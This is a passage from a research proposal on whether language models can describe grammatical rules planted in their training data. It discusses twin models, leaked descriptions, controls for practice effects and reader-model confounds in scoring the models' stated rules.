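A misleading statement gives a negative score. If the reader's accuracy fell to 40%, the score would be −0.24. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictor models into giving the wrong answer.

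### Reading the results

If the twins state their undocumented rules as well as their documented ones, they didn't need a description to do so, which would count against the claim that models learn to describe language mainly from text about language. If they state only the documented ones, the other results bear on the five explanations for a failure to state a rule, as the table shows. In the table, the "described twin" has read a description of the rule and the "undescribed twin" has not.

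| Explanation | Results that would favour it | Results that would leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|
| No general rule | Accurate on familiar nouns, near 50% on new ones | Accurate only on new nouns that closely resemble familiar ones |
| Out of reach | Both twins are accurate on new nouns and the described twin states the rule, but hints and practice barely help the undescribed twin | Neither twin can state the rule, so the models may be too small to state any rule |
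| Not called up | A correct hint or a little practice produces a statement that carries most of the knowledge, and the control model gains nothing | The control model gains as much, so the hint or practice may have supplied the rule |
| Human-imitating answer | The model repeats a folk rule where its text contains one, but states the true rule for similar patterns without one | The model answers that there is no rule, whether or not its text contains a folk rule |
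| No short statement | The best statements from the model, experts and an automated search all carry about half, while a new model trained on examples does as well as the original | New statements keep raising the score, so a better one may exist |

The last row compares a model trained on examples with one limited to stated criteria, as Spangher and colleagues did for their articulability gap.

"Out of reach" will be the hardest explanation to establish. If it is correct, hints and practice will fail, but they might also fail because the researchers chose them badly. The case for this explanation would be stronger if the same hints and practice worked for other planted rules.

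A correct statement would also not show whether the model had special access to its own workings. To test this, researchers could show an outside model a sample of the twin's choices and ask it for the rule. If its statement were as informative as the twin's own, there would be no sign of special access. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that models' own explanations were more useful than those from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger. For planted rules, the near-twin test would be a stricter check.

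### Leaked descriptions

If the researchers missed a description of a rule, they could wrongly conclude that the model had worked out the rule itself. The planting program could also create such a description by accident. If a grammar page explains how to use "several", replacing that word with "dax" would turn the page into a false description of "dax", so the program has to skip such pages.

Searches will never find every description of a rule, so researchers could test how many missed descriptions it would take to change the result. They could train extra copies of the model with 1, 10 or 100 descriptions of a rule. Misra and Mahowald tested a similar worry by adding 300 examples of an ungrammatical order to their text, as if a filter had missed them, and their conclusions did not change. If a copy needs 100 descriptions before it can state the rule, a few missed passages hardly matter.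 If one is enough, the search has to be almost perfect, and results for natural rules would be hard to trust.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training passage contributed to an output, could help find leaks. Researchers would rank passages by how much they support the model's stated rule and read the top ones. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that highly ranked passages do not always contain the property being studied, so finding no description among them would not prove that the training data contains none.

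### Practice that teaches the rule

Training a model to report other rules could teach it the rule under test, for example by showing it that conditions often involve people and things. The practice set should leave out every rule with a similar condition. Sherburn and colleagues had a related problem with multiple-choice questions. A model could find a single missing rule by elimination, so they left out two rules at a time.

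The control model is the most direct check. It gets the same practice but has never seen "dax" and "fep" used consistently. If it also starts to state the rule, it must have learned the rule from the practice.

Learning speed gives weaker evidence. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned to match medical terms with their identifiers. It stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data on terms it already partly knew, but went on learning the others until the twentieth. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training:

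excess description length = Σ (loss on answer i before training on it − the finished model's average loss on new answers).

If each of the first ten practice answers takes 3 more bits to encode than the final average and the rest take no extra bits, the total excess is 30 bits. A small total suggests that the practice mostly brought out what the model already knew. But choosing one of twenty equally likely conditions takes only about 4.3 bits, so the model could have learned the whole rule during practice even if the total is small. This measure can therefore support the comparison with the control model but cannot replace it.

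Practice may also change how the model uses the words, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained models to report their own behaviour. Researchers should therefore repeat the direct measure afterwards. If they use the reader to predict the model's own choices, they should repeat the reader's baseline too. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to behave as its explanations described raised a predictor's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% even when the predictor saw no explanation. Researchers using the old baseline would have attributed that gain to the explanation.

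### Rules worked out on the spot

A model could infer the rule from examples in its prompt, so the requests in step 5 contain no examples. Judgements and requests for the rule also need separate conversations, or the model could generalise from its earlier answers. It may still write examples while reasoning, such as "dax sailors, fep lamps", and find the pattern in them. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning would show how much they depend on that reasoning.

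A model might also guess a plausible condition, such as people versus things, for every pair of words. *Connecting the Dots* uses a baseline that would suit this problem. It estimates how often a model would define a function correctly by chance by measuring how often the model gives the same definition for other functions. Likewise, a correct statement about "dax" should count for little if the model gives the same statement for pairs that follow other rules.

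### Readers who fill in the gaps

A reader may choose correctly without using the statement. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a classifier's answers. On several datasets, models that knew only the task and the names of the possible answers were right more than 70% of the time, although always predicting the true answer would have scored 50%. Giving the models explanations helped little. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, the highest-scoring "explanation" revealed which label stood for which name.

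Using invented words in the test sentences removes most of this problem for both kinds of rule. A statement could still give away answers by listing nouns, so the test should exclude any noun that appears in the statement. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several reader models and including more cases where the original model was wrong, since a reader cannot predict those errors just by knowing the right answer.

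Another safeguard is to let readers answer that the statement does not settle a case, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) does. These answers would show which cases the statement fails to cover, and counting each one as half right would give the same average score as guessing.

### Small models

The planted rules give the cleanest comparison, but they are tested in the models least like those people use. Chen and Jumelet found with Gemma 3 that the gap between a model's predictions and its answers can be much wider in small models. A small twin might therefore fail to state a rule that a larger model could state after reading the same text. It might also learn only part of a rule. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) concludes that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters learned the form of the "let alone" construction but not its meaning.

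The described twin partly guards against this, because its success would show that a model of that size can state the rule. But it may only be repeating a passage, which is easier than writing a description for the first time. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with models of several sizes and see whether the difference between the twins shrinks.

Researchers could also teach the rules to a large open model by continuing its training on the altered text, with and without the descriptions. They would have less control over what this model knows, because it would already have read a great deal of ordinary grammar. If the large model stated undocumented rules that the small twins could not, the twins' size would explain their failure better than the missing descriptions would.
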